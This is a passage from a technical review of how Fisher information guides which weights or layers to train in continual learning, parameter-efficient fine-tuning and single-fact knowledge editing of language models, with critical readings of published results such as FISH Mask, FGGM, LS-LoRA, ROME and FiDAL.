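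Two earlier studies link overlap to forgetting. In *Overcoming Barriers to Skill Injection in Language Modeling* (2022), training the small language model DistilBERT on arithmetic badly damaged its ability to judge grammar, but it kept much of its ability to tell whether two sentences mean the same thing. The paper attributes this difference to the weights examined being more sensitive to the grammar test. *Learning Non-linguistic Skills without Sacrificing Linguistic Proficiency* (2023) reports that arithmetic shared more sensitive weights with the grammar test in early layers than in late ones.

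This fits the idea that shared high-Fisher weights cause interference, but a comparison of two language tests is weak evidence. Performance on a test that is sensitive to changes throughout the model would also fall more after any update, whether or not the test depended on the same weights as arithmetic. One could separate these explanations by scaling each test's Fisher values to the same total and checking whether the overlap still predicts how much performance falls.

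### Fisher information as a routing signal

An early attempt to steer learning away from high-Fisher places chose among modules while the network was training. Amer and Maul (2019), in *Reducing Catastrophic Forgetting in Modular Neural Networks by Dynamic Information Balancing*, built a small image classifier with two stages of ten interchangeable modules. (A module here is a small network or output layer, not one weight matrix of a transformer.) In each stage a router, itself a small network, sent every image through one module. Reinforcement learning trained the router with the reward

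$$r = -\lambda\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_i}\sum_{n}\log p_\theta(y_n\mid x_n)\right)^2$$

where $M$ is the set of weights in the modules used for a batch. The router thus earned more for choosing modules with low squared gradients, which Amer and Maul treat as a measure of how much information a module already holds. For each task, a second small network learned to imitate the router's choices so that the classifier could repeat them later.

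They tested the system on five tasks, each of which was to tell two handwritten digits apart. These are the average errors on all five tasks at the end:

| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network with EWC | 38.7% |
| Ordinary network with EWC and a separate output layer per task | 25.2% |
| Random routing with EWC | 33.4% |
| Fisher routing without EWC | 23.0% |
| Fisher routing with EWC | 4.3% |

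The advantage was much smaller on two other sets of tasks. On the shuffled-pixel tasks, Fisher routing with EWC had an error of 2.3%, compared with 2.7% for the ordinary network with EWC and separate output layers. On wildlife photographs, their errors were 22.7% and 25.1%, with standard deviations of two to three points.

By the argument above, this reward uses the wrong Fisher information for protecting old tasks, because its gradients come from the current task's images. Amer and Maul recognise this and leave the protection of earlier tasks to EWC. They say routing mainly reduces interference between examples within a task.

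Another explanation is that the router sent different tasks to different modules. A module trained on earlier digits may give confident wrong answers on new ones, which produces large gradients, so the router selects other modules. Random routing spreads every task over all the modules, so each new task overwrites what they learned from earlier ones. A control could assign fixed modules to each task without using Fisher information. If it performed as well as the router, the benefit would come from keeping the tasks apart.

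### Where the argument can fail

The formula holds only for small steps, yet it assigns the largest steps to the weights with the least old-task Fisher information. In the three-module example, module 3 moves 16 times as far as module 1. If a weight's estimated Fisher information is zero, the formula puts no limit on its step. Implementations of such methods therefore commonly add a constant to $F_{old}$ before dividing by it. The constant can change the ranking. In the example, adding 1 gives the modules values of 0.94, 2 and 0.8, so module 3 falls from joint best to worst. Estimation error makes the problem worse, because dividing by $F_{old}$ favours weights whose sensitivity was underestimated.

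Fisher information also becomes outdated as the weights change. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) compared a penalty that used a stored full Fisher matrix from the old task with a new method, Equilibrium Fisher Control. The new method stores only the diagonal and recovers the interactions between weights from the network's activity on each new example. Old-task loss rose by a similar amount under both, but old-task accuracy fell less with Equilibrium Fisher Control. De Haan and colleagues suspect that the stored matrix no longer described the network well. The ranking of new-task Fisher values was fairly stable in Zhang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, but no one has shown that old-task values are equally stable while a language model learns a new task.

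The diagonal leaves out interactions that can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an old task depends only on the sum of two weights and a new task only on their difference:

$$F_{old} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad F_{new} = \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Although the diagonals are identical, learning and interference can still be separated. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes the new task's outputs and leaves the old task's outputs unchanged. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) therefore compares tasks by the overlap between their most sensitive directions, each of which can involve many weights.

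de Haan and colleagues measured how much the diagonal misses in a network small enough to compute the full matrix, with two hidden layers of 64 units. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match, the diagonal's similarity to the full matrix was only 0.09. This means that the diagonal entries held less than 1% of the total when all the matrix's entries were squared and added up. The score exaggerates the practical loss, since EWC with the diagonal still reduced forgetting compared with plain training. Training was matched so that every method reached 90% accuracy on the new task after the same number of steps, which makes this a fair comparison of forgetting.

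A better Fisher matrix doesn't prevent every kind of forgetting either. In a harder version of the test, the classifier had to choose among all the digits without being told which task an image came from. A penalty with the full old-task Fisher matrix failed there, as EWC did. Each new-task example lowers the outputs for old digits, and a penalty that depends only on the weights can't remove that part of the gradient separately for each example. With five tasks, EWC ended at 19.8% accuracy and Equilibrium Fisher Control at 51.4%, while a method that kept 200 old examples for further training reached 71.1%. Equilibrium Fisher Control also needs many passes through the network per step, so it is impractical for large models.

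For a language model, the more basic difficulty is obtaining $F_{old}$ at all. Developers rarely publish the pretraining data, and "old abilities" cover far more than any one dataset. Computing the model Fisher at least requires only prompts. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a reference dataset to represent the abilities to be preserved when editing a model. This doesn't protect abilities that depend on directions the reference data doesn't exercise. For example, a set of English reasoning problems might leave a model's Swahili unprotected.

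Their method also handles training that stops before the loss reaches a minimum, as it usually does for language models. The old loss can then still have a gradient, so a formula based on curvature alone doesn't describe how it changes. Ikram and colleagues instead use a Bregman divergence, which subtracts the part of the change in loss that is linear in the model's outputs. The KL limit used above has the same advantage, because its gradient is zero at the starting point wherever training stopped. However, both measure how far the model has moved from the original, and neither bounds every change in the old loss.

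A match between where updates occur and where Fisher information is high is only a correlation. It doesn't show that training those parts of the model caused the learning, or that sparing them would have prevented the forgetting. Interventions are more informative. Shi and colleagues trained a model on one task with one set of heads and on a second task with another set, then restored the first set to its original values. Performance dropped sharply on the first task but stayed about the same on the second. The first skill therefore depended on the changes to the first set of heads, while the second largely did not.

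A comparable test of the ratio would train four masks of equal size, one for each combination of high or low new-task Fisher information and high or low old-task Fisher information, until all four reached the same performance on the new task. If the argument is right, the mask with high new-task and low old-task Fisher information should lead to the least forgetting. If retention depended only on how far the weights moved or how long training took, old-task Fisher information would not help predict forgetting once those were equal.

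## How well do methods that select by Fisher score work?

Training only the weights with the highest Fisher scores can match full fine-tuning while changing less than 1% of a model. It is uncertain how much better this is than training randomly chosen weights, because experiments rarely use a learning rate suited to the random choice. For methods that select whole layers, the advantage over random layers is usually under two points on the new task. Most methods compute Fisher information only on the new task, so their scores don't measure which old abilities an update would damage.

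### FISH Mask

*Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) introduced FISH Mask mainly to save storage and communication. A developer who fine-tunes BERT for many tasks normally keeps a full copy of the model for each one, but a sparse update requires only the changed weights and their positions. Sung and colleagues compute the empirical Fisher on 1,024 examples of the new task, rank all of the model's individual weights together, and train only the highest-ranked ones and the new output layer that each task needs.

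They tested the method on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, with a BERT model of 330 million weights:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Average GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 82.5 |
| FISH Mask | 0.5% | 82.6 |
| Random mask | 0.5% | 76.8 |
| FISH Mask | 0.08% | 81.3 |
| Bias terms only | 0.08% | 81.2 |

FISH Mask matched full fine-tuning and beat a random mask of the same size by 5.8 points. Most of that gap came from three tests. In one, judging whether sentences were grammatical, the model scored 61.6 with FISH Mask and 43.2 with the random mask. On sentiment, the scores were much closer, at 94.7 and 93.4. At the smaller mask size, FISH Mask did no better than the much simpler method of training only BERT's bias terms (constants added to a module's output). Many newer models have few or no bias terms, so that method isn't always available.

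The random mask may have done badly because its learning rate was too low. Sung and colleagues tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.0001 for the masks, but up to 0.001 for the bias terms. When Xu and Zhang later tuned the rate on image classification, the best one was usually 0.00001 for full fine-tuning and 0.001 for a random 1% mask. They also trained a random 0.1% of the weights in the language model OPT-1.3B and got an average score of 70.9 on 11 tests, compared with 70.2 for full fine-tuning. These results come from other models and tests, so they don't prove that a random mask would have caught up on GLUE, but they make it hard to attribute all 5.8 points to Fisher information.

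FISH Mask reached the same average validation score, 82.5, with the model Fisher and the empirical Fisher, and 32 examples were enough to reach the best performance. A mask depends only on the ranking of the weights, so an error in the overall scale of the Fisher estimate, which can ruin EWC, does not affect it.

A fixed mask worked much less well in a network that started from random weights. When Sung and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, full training reached 93.9% accuracy, a fixed 0.5% FISH Mask reached 78.5%, and a new FISH Mask at every epoch reached 90.5%. Changing the mask lets more weights change over the whole run, but this can't be the only reason for the improvement, because new random masks at every epoch reached only 74.8%. The Fisher ranking probably goes out of date faster in an untrained network than in a pretrained one.

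FISH Mask didn't become a standard method. The 2023 survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* rates it about as good as small added networks but worse than LoRA. The survey also calls the method inefficient on current hardware, which has little support for sparse operations. Interest has returned with Zhang and colleagues' use of Fisher masks in reinforcement learning.

### Fisher scores inside adapters

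Some later methods apply Fisher scores to LoRA's own weights, which avoids computing gradients for the whole model. *FISH-Tuning* (Xue, Dong and colleagues, 2025) computes the empirical Fisher on the new task for every entry of the adapter matrices and trains only the highest-scoring entries. With BERT on GLUE, this raised the average score by 0.5 to 1.8 points over ordinary LoRA with the same number of trainable entries. However, the trained entries were selected from the top five layers, while ordinary LoRA had adapters in only the top one to four, so part of the gain may come from reaching more layers. In UniPELT, which combines several kinds of adapter, selecting entries this way lowered the average by 1.8 to 3.0 points.

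Fisher scores can also determine how much rank each adapter gets, so that every layer can have one. *FIM-LoRA* (2026) measures the scores before training. LoRA normally starts with one of its two matrices at zero, which makes the other's gradient zero, so only the matrix that starts at zero provides useful scores at that point. *LAARA* (2026) instead keeps a running average of squared gradients for both matrices during training. It warns that the raw scores differ too much in scale between types of projection to be used directly for assigning rank. This scale problem affects all diagonal Fisher values.

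### FGGM and the trade-off between learning and retention

FISH Mask was not designed to prevent forgetting, but Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FGGM*, use a similar mask for that purpose. Before each new task, they compute the empirical Fisher on that task's data. They then add up the values of all the weights that feed one output neuron of a matrix:

$$\hat F_r = \sum_c \hat F_{r,c}$$

Here $r$ is the output neuron and $c$ runs over its inputs. By default, FGGM trains the 30% of neurons with the highest sums and freezes the rest. So it selects groups of weights within a matrix, each much smaller than a layer or module.

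This rule trains the weights that matter most for the new task, regardless of how much they matter for old tasks. It can protect old abilities only by leaving 70% of the weights unchanged.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B on the eight tasks of TRACE in sequence. The "general" score below averages six tests of other abilities, and the TRACE score reflects both how well the model learned the tasks and how well it kept them. MIGU is an earlier method that selects weights by the size of a module's outputs:

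| Method | Weights trained | General | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 52.5 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100% | 50.9 | 49.2 |
| EWC | 100% | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| MIGU | 30% | 55.2 | 44.1 |
| FGGM | 10% | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| FGGM | 30% | 55.8 | 46.0 |
| FGGM | 50% | 53.8 | 49.6 |

The paper reports that FGGM improves general abilities by 9.6% over ordinary fine-tuning and performance on TRACE by 4.4% over MIGU. These are relative gains, equal to 4.9 and 1.9 points. The abstract compares FGGM with each baseline on the measure that favors FGGM more. On TRACE, FGGM scored 3.2 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning, and on general abilities it beat MIGU by only about half a point.

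A stronger result for FGGM comes from training 50% of the weights. The model then scored slightly higher on TRACE than it did with ordinary fine-tuning, and 2.9 points higher on general abilities, so it didn't keep its old abilities just by learning less. But a random 50% mask might have done the same, and Tan and colleagues did not test one.

One experiment compared different ways of choosing the same share of weights to train. Selecting single weights instead of whole neurons lowered the general score by 0.9 points and the TRACE score by 0.3. Summing the Fisher values over outputs instead of inputs lowered them by 2.6 and 2.9 points. Which weights are trained therefore seems to matter even when their number is fixed, although the differences could be due to chance if each version was run only once.

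The general score also isn't a pure measure of retention. A method that only preserved old abilities would have ended near the original model's 52.5, but every version of FGGM scored higher, and the score rose as FGGM trained fewer weights. Training on TRACE must have improved something the general tests measure, such as following instructions, and a small update may have brought that benefit with less damage.

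EWC scored low on the general tests because its Fisher information came from earlier TRACE tasks and didn't measure which weights the general tests depend on.

### Whole layers of BERT

Lodha, Belapurkar and colleagues (2023), in *On Surgical Fine-tuning for Language Encoders*, used Fisher scores to choose whole layers. They computed Fisher information on 100 examples of the new task and scored each layer by the square root of the sum of its squared diagonal Fisher entries. A few very sensitive weights affect this score more than they would affect a mean. The researchers then trained the one to five highest-scoring layers of a 12-layer BERT model.

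Training five layers brought performance within about five points of full fine-tuning on most of 15 tests. BERT can therefore learn these tasks without changing every layer, but this doesn't show that Fisher information found the right layers. Lodha and colleagues test the selection of layers better by also training the single layer with the lowest score.

Updating only the layer with the highest Fisher score did better than updating only the layer with the lowest on seven tests and worse on five. The other three tests are uninformative because every choice of layers gave exactly the same test score as full fine-tuning. On grammatical judgements the highest-scoring layer led by 42.2 to 20.8, but on matching questions to answers it trailed by 85.1 to 89.9. On four tests, updating the lowest-scoring layer alone did slightly better than updating the five highest-scoring layers together.

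The layer ranking barely changed over ten epochs of training, but a stable ranking can still be a poor guide to which layer learns best.

### FLoE trains layers with low Fisher information

FLoE appears to follow the same approach as these methods, but its equations lead to the opposite choice. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *FLoE*, begin by training adapters in all layers on a sample of data. They then ask which of the original weights the adapted model could do without. With $\theta$ for the original weights, $\phi$ for the adapters' contribution and $m$ for a mask of zeros and ones, the model's weights become

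$$\tilde\theta = m\odot\theta + \phi$$

Setting an entry of $m$ to zero removes an original weight and leaves only the adapter's contribution. FLoE chooses the set $Z$ of removed weights by solving

$$\min_Z \sum_{i\in Z} I_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i\in Z} T_i \le C$$

$I_i$ is the empirical Fisher on the sample data, computed for the mask entry instead of the weight. For a single weight it equals $\theta_i^2F_i$, twice the pruning score mentioned earlier, so it estimates the damage from removing that weight. $T_i$ is the size of the pretraining gradient multiplied by the weight, which estimates how much removing the weight would change the pretraining loss. $C$ is the upper limit on that change.

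As stated, the problem is best solved by removing nothing, because every removal adds to the sum. The published algorithm avoids this by using as much of the budget as it can. It tries different numbers of whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and removes those with the *lowest* Fisher information. FLoE then puts adapters in the layers that lost the most, on the reasoning that an adapter matters most where it has to replace original weights.

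Suppose two layers each have three neurons, and all six use equal resources. Their Fisher values are 1, 2 and 9 in layer 1, and 4, 5 and 6 in layer 2. If the budget allows three removals, the algorithm removes the neurons with values 1, 2 and 4. Layer 1 loses two neurons and layer 2 loses one, so layer 1 gets the adapter. Ranking the layers by total Fisher information would have selected layer 2, which has a total of 15, compared with 12 for layer 1.

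The method therefore trains the layers whose original components have low Fisher information on the sample data. Two later steps can change the order somewhat. One swaps removed components for others, and the other replaces the zeros and ones with continuous values that best reproduce each layer's output.

The budget $C$ makes FLoE one of the few methods that take old abilities into account. This is a step towards the rule that a weight's value for training depends on its gradient and its old-task Fisher information together. But the algorithm uses one average cost for all attention heads and another for all neurons, so these costs affect how many heads and neurons it removes, but not which ones. The final model also keeps all its original weights, so the damage from removing a weight is only an indirect guide to the damage from adding an adapter beside it.

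Training fewer layers helped slightly, but choosing them by FLoE's rule added little. With Llama 2 7B, adapters in 8 layers scored 46.5% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 45.8% for adapters in all 32. On a mixture of reasoning tasks, the 8-layer version scored 44.5% and the 32-layer version 41.6%. With 12 to 26 layers, FLoE's choice beat random layers by only 0.03 to 0.9 points on MMLU, where the standard error of each score is about 0.4 points. On medical questions, 20 random layers did slightly better than FLoE's 20. Wang, Gao and colleagues drew the random layers with only one seed, and none of these tests measures the loss of unrelated abilities.

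### LS-LoRA: from Fisher scores to a cheaper measure

Pang and colleagues developed LS-LoRA (layer-selective LoRA) to balance learning and retention by choosing which layers to train. Their trials with Llama 3.2 1B on mathematics are good evidence that a layer's location affects both learning and retention, because each run trained only one layer. They don't report whether the layers with the highest Fisher scores gave the best results.

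Their Fisher score for each layer, which was high near the input and rose again near the output, requires a backward pass through the model, so they looked for a measure that needs only a forward pass. They chose the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output, averaged over $N$ examples:

$$s_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\langle h_i^{(l-1)},\,h_i^{(l)}\rangle}{\|h_i^{(l-1)}\|\;\|h_i^{(l)}\|}$$

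Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of the last input token after layer $l$. A similarity near 1 means the layer hardly changes the vector's direction. Shao and colleagues used much the same measure to identify idle layers.

The link to Fisher information comes from the way a layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the similarity is low, the layer must be adding something large. Making its output weights 1% larger would make that addition about 1% larger too. If the answer's probability depends on the addition, it must also respond to those weights, and so the gradient cannot be tiny. Pang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the layer's Fisher score $I_l$:

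$$I_l \ge A_l\,(1-s_l)$$

The factor $A_l$ depends on how strongly the answer responds to what the layer adds, on the size of the vectors, and on the number and size of the layer's weights. Since $A_l$ can differ between layers, the bound doesn't guarantee that similarity and Fisher score rank the layers in the same order.

In practice, layers with low similarity usually had high Fisher scores. Across four models and two tasks (mathematics and code), the rank correlation between similarity and Fisher score ranged from −0.76 to −0.91.

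LS-LoRA puts adapters in every layer with a similarity below 0.85 and leaves the other layers unchanged. It makes this choice once, before training, from 100 examples of the new task. The calculation took 2.8 seconds for Llama 3.2 3B. These are the average scores after training on mathematics, with mathematics first and commonsense reasoning second:

| Layers with adapters | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
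|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.6 / 33.4 | 55.0 / 59.1 | 54.3 / 32.0 | 38.1 / 64.4 |
| All | 51.8 / 25.8 | 65.8 / 43.8 | 64.0 / 25.4 | 55.4 / 37.0 |
| All, with EWC | 51.9 / 27.5 | 65.2 / 50.9 | 62.5 / 29.1 | 55.1 / 39.9 |
| Random, same number as LS-LoRA | 51.4 / 27.1 | 65.3 / 56.7 | 64.3 / 29.1 | 55.7 / 38.5 |
| LS-LoRA | 52.2 / 31.8 | 66.9 / 58.1 | 64.8 / 34.8 | 56.2 / 46.2 |

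On Llama 3.2 3B, LS-LoRA scored 66.9 in mathematics and 58.1 in commonsense reasoning, compared with 65.8 and 43.8 for adapters in all layers. It had higher average scores than ordinary LoRA on both measures in every model, and the same was true after training on code. This consistency matters because the gains in mathematics are small. One of the three mathematics tests has only 254 questions, so a difference of about one point in a single model could easily be chance.

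LS-LoRA also retained more commonsense performance than EWC in all four models. The comparison covers only one version of EWC, and a different penalty strength might have changed the result. L2-SP, a penalty that treats all weights equally, retained more than EWC in three of the four models, but it learned much less mathematics on Llama 3.2 1B, where it scored 46.2.

### How much comes from the choice of layers?

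The results with randomly chosen layers show that part of LS-LoRA's benefit comes from having fewer adapters. On Llama 3.2 3B, putting adapters in random layers raised commonsense performance by 12.9 points over putting them in all layers, and LS-LoRA's choice of layers added only 1.4 more. In the other models, the choice of layers mattered more than the number. Compared with random layers, LS-LoRA's choice added 4.7 points on Llama 3.2 1B, 5.7 on Llama 3 8B and 7.7 on Mistral 7B. These differences are substantial, but Pang and colleagues give only one random result per model, and a different random draw could change it.

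It is less clear that Fisher information is the reason. LS-LoRA selects layers by similarity, and Pang and colleagues did not test a version that selects them by Fisher score. The two measures also follow a similar pattern over depth, so they could correlate strongly even if neither depends much on the task. A ranking of Llama 3.2 3B's layers from a single example correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from 1,000 examples, which suggests that the choice of layers depends mostly on the model. A fixed rule of training the first layers and the last few might work just as well.

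A high Fisher score on the new task also does not explain why the model keeps its commonsense performance, since the Fisher scores for the commonsense tests are unknown. The model may keep it because training the most sensitive layers lets it learn with smaller changes.

The type of adapter can matter as much as its location. On Llama 3.2 3B, PiSSA adapters in all layers scored 66.2 in mathematics and 59.0 in commonsense reasoning, close to LS-LoRA's results. Using PiSSA only in the layers that LS-LoRA selected raised the scores to 67.6 and 64.7, so the gains from adapter type and layer selection can add up.

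### Do the commonsense tests measure retention?

Some of the commonsense scores are hard to explain as changes in knowledge. Llama 3 8B scored 32.0 before fine-tuning, far below the 59.1 of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, but 61.7 after fine-tuning on code with ordinary LoRA. Code examples are unlikely to have taught the model that much about everyday situations. More probably, the original model often failed to give answers in the form the test expected, and fine-tuning on code corrected this.

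The opposite seems to have happened after training on mathematics. Llama 3 8B with adapters in all layers scored 18.5% on Social IQA, one of the three tests. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33%. A model that had only lost knowledge should still score close to that, so many of its answers were probably in a form that didn't count.

Guessing on all three tests would give an average of about 28%. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B both started only a few points above that, so their scores after mathematics training tell us little about how much knowledge they retained. Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B are better tests of this because they started near 60%. LS-LoRA's advantage over randomly chosen layers was 1.4 points on one of these two models and 7.7 on the other.

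Losing the ability to answer in the required form is still a loss for users, and LS-LoRA may help prevent it. But a few examples in the prompt might restore that ability, though they would not restore lost knowledge. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers would separate the two kinds of loss, because the model would not have to write an answer.

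## Which layers should be changed to edit a single fact?

Editing methods can usually replace a fact by rewriting one matrix in almost any layer, and the layer where the fact seems to be stored is a poor predictor of where an edit will succeed. Restricting edits to one well-chosen layer has prevented most of the damage to general abilities, and so has restricting them to directions that hardly affect other outputs. The second restriction left more room for new facts.

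### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Knowledge editing changes a trained model's answer to a particular question while leaving its other answers alone. The best-known methods first locate the fact and then rewrite weights at that location. They locate it by causal tracing, which Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

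1. Run the model normally and save its internal vectors. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the token vectors of "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved MLP outputs for one token in a few neighbouring layers. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the answer those outputs carried.

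ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in 2022, then rewrites a single MLP down-projection $W$. It treats the matrix as a memory that turns an input $k$, the key, into an output $v$, the value. For the fact in question, ROME finds the key $k_*$ that the subject produces and a value $v_*$ that leads to the new answer. It then looks for the matrix $\hat W$ that gives $v_*$ for $k_*$ while changing the outputs for many other keys $K$ as little as possible:

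$$\min_{\hat W}\|\hat WK - WK\|^2 \;\;\text{subject to}\;\; \hat Wk_* = v_*$$

With $C = KK^\top$, the solution is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

The added matrix has rank 1, and the factor $C^{-1}$ reduces changes to the weights on inputs that are highly active on other text. Suppose the new key activates two neurons equally, but the first neuron's squared activity on other text is 100 times the second's. The first neuron's weights then change by a hundredth as much as the second's. ROME therefore limits the direction of an edit as well as its location. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

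Researchers judge an edit by its success on the original prompt, its generalisation to paraphrases and its side effects on other answers.

### Does tracing find the right layer?

ROME's usual layer comes from tracing results averaged over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether the tracing result for one fact predicts how well an edit of that fact works. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already knew. They traced each fact and then used ROME to replace it with a false one, trying nine different layers. Their measure of success was the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

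$$\frac{p_{after} - p_{before}}{1 - p_{before}}$$

In layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with stronger tracing effects had slightly lower editing success (a correlation of −0.13). In most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Tracing may have added little partly because there was little left to explain. ROME's average success was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. But tracing also added only 2.4 points for paraphrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained just 27.9% of the variance.

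Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance in editing success. This maximum came when they fine-tuned the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject, which is the task most like tracing. Tracing also didn't help much with the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, adding only 0.2 percentage points for ordinary ROME edits.

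The layer where tracing finds a fact isn't necessarily the best layer to edit. Tracing identifies activations that carry an answer during one run of the model, but the weights that can produce a different answer may be in other layers. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a change in one layer can override information from several others. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

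Similarly, a layer with high Fisher information for the old answer is not necessarily the best place to store a new one.

The best layers to edit for limiting side effects can also differ from the best layers for making the edit succeed. To measure damage to a subject's other properties, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model continue the phrase "[subject] is a" and checked how probable its continuations remained after the edit. Editing later layers generally preserved these descriptions better, although editing earlier layers did better on the other measures.

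### One layer for every fact

If tracing can't pick a layer for each fact, a single layer might work for all of them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, call a fixed layer "golden" if editing it for every fact in a dataset works about as well as editing each fact's own best layer. To test whether such layers exist, they edited every fact in five datasets at every layer of three models, using an improved version of ROME.

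The difference between using the best fixed layer and using the best layer for each fact was not statistically significant in 5 of the 15 cases, and it was small in most of the others. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the best fixed layer reached 98.7% accuracy on the CounterFact dataset, compared with 100% for the best layer per fact. The largest gaps were on WikiBio, a set of biographies, where the fixed layer was 6.4 points behind in GPT-2 XL and 7.6 points behind in Gemma 3 12B.

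This is good evidence for using a fixed layer, because the comparison was with each fact's best layer, found by trying them all, and no practical method could choose better. But "best" meant best at producing the new answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much choosing a layer separately for each fact could reduce side effects.

Trying every layer is slow, so Datta and colleagues propose Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which was 30 to 60 times faster in their tests. For each layer $L$, it multiplies the gradient for the old answer by the gradient for the new one and adds up the results over a sample of edits:

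$$\phi_L = \sum_i \nabla_L\ell(q_i, old_i)^\top\,\nabla_L\ell(q_i, new_i)$$

LGA edits the layer with the highest score, after excluding extreme values. If the old and new answers were identical, the score would be proportional to the layer's total empirical Fisher. These results are for ZsRE, a set of factual questions. Each cell gives the accuracy on the edited question, the accuracy on a paraphrase, and the share of unrelated output that stayed the same:

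| Layer chosen by | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance (average of three) | 85.4 / 59.2 / 97.0 | 95.8 / 81.2 / 98.9 | 82.0 / 76.9 / 79.9 |
| Average causal tracing | 96.7 / 74.7 / 96.1 | 95.9 / 88.6 / 99.2 | 85.8 / 70.4 / 94.2 |
| LGA | 98.5 / 81.5 / 95.4 | 96.3 / 89.9 / 99.3 | 95.4 / 88.0 / 77.4 |

Average tracing mostly did better than chance, so it can help find a reasonable layer for a whole model, though it is little help for individual facts. The layer chosen by LGA produced the new answers most reliably, but in Gemma it left far less of the unrelated output unchanged than the layer chosen by tracing.

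The reasons for using both gradients are weak. Datta and colleagues show that a high score guarantees that a small edit is enough. But the smallest edit that lowers the new answer's loss by $\delta$ has length $\delta/\|g_{new}\|$, which doesn't depend on the old answer's gradient. On WikiBio, a version that used only the new answer's gradient gave the same results as LGA in Llama and Gemma, and did worse only in GPT-2 XL.

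Which layer is golden also depends on the measure. For Gemma on ZsRE, layer 18 was best for the edited question, layer 40 for paraphrases and layer 11 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. The layer with the best overall score ranged from 11 to 41 across the five datasets. Still, choosing the layer on a different dataset lowered accuracy on the edited questions by only 1.8 points on average, which suggests that many layers are nearly as good as the best one for making the model give the new answer.

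### A different layer for each fact

FiDAL instead uses Fisher information to choose a location for every edit. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Driven Adaptive Locating for Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, argue that facts differ in where a model represents them, so no fixed layer can suit them all. FiDAL first attaches a small probe to every MLP matrix:

$$\tilde W = W\odot(\mathbf 1 + h\,w^\top)$$

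Here $\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones, and $h$ and $w$ are trainable vectors that scale the rows and columns of $W$. FiDAL trains only these vectors on the new fact for 60 steps, then scores each matrix by the average Fisher information of its probe. An existing editing method then changes the one or two highest-scoring matrices.

Like the pruning score described earlier, the probe measures sensitivity to relative changes, which avoids some of the raw diagonal's problems with scale. But FiDAL uses Fisher information only from the new task, so it does not measure how much the edit would disturb other facts.

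Xu and colleagues added FiDAL to three editing methods on Qwen2.5-7B and used it to choose one matrix to edit for each fact. The methods include AlphaEdit, which keeps a matrix's outputs unchanged on a set of reference inputs, and UnKE, which normally retrains a whole layer.

| Method | New answer | Subject under another name | Reasoning with the new fact | Other correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
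| MEMIT | 98.2% | 78.3% | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| MEMIT with FiDAL | 98.9% | 83.0% | 43.2% | 52.8% |
| UnKE | 99.4% | 76.8% | 35.3% | 48.6% |
| UnKE with FiDAL | 99.4% | 82.1% | 40.1% | 61.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 75.2% | 36.7% | 60.8% |
| AlphaEdit with FiDAL | 99.2% | 81.4% | 38.8% | 63.4% |

The last column covers questions with several correct answers, where the edit should replace only one of them.

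These results are consistent with the evidence for golden layers. FiDAL barely improved the success of the edit itself, where a fixed layer already does well. It mainly improved generalisation and reduced side effects, and Datta and colleagues didn't compare a fixed layer with the best layer for each fact on those measures.

They also don't show that each fact needs its own layer, because the comparison is with each method's default location, and a better fixed matrix might have brought the same gains. FiDAL may also have helped by changing fewer weights, since it edited one matrix, while MEMIT normally edits several layers and UnKE edits a whole layer. When Xu and colleagues let FiDAL edit five matrices instead of one, the share of other correct answers it kept fell from 61.1% to 56.1%.

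The evidence is therefore stronger for editing a fixed layer than for choosing the layer adaptively. To show that adaptive choice is better, FiDAL would have to outperform the best fixed matrix for the same dataset while editing the same number of weights.

### Restricting the direction

CrispEdit (Ikram et al., February 2026) fine-tunes several layers on the new answers without trying to locate the fact. It removes the part of each gradient that lies along directions where the loss on reference text curves most sharply, and leaves the rest unchanged. The constrained update derived earlier instead shrinks movement gradually as old-task Fisher information rises.

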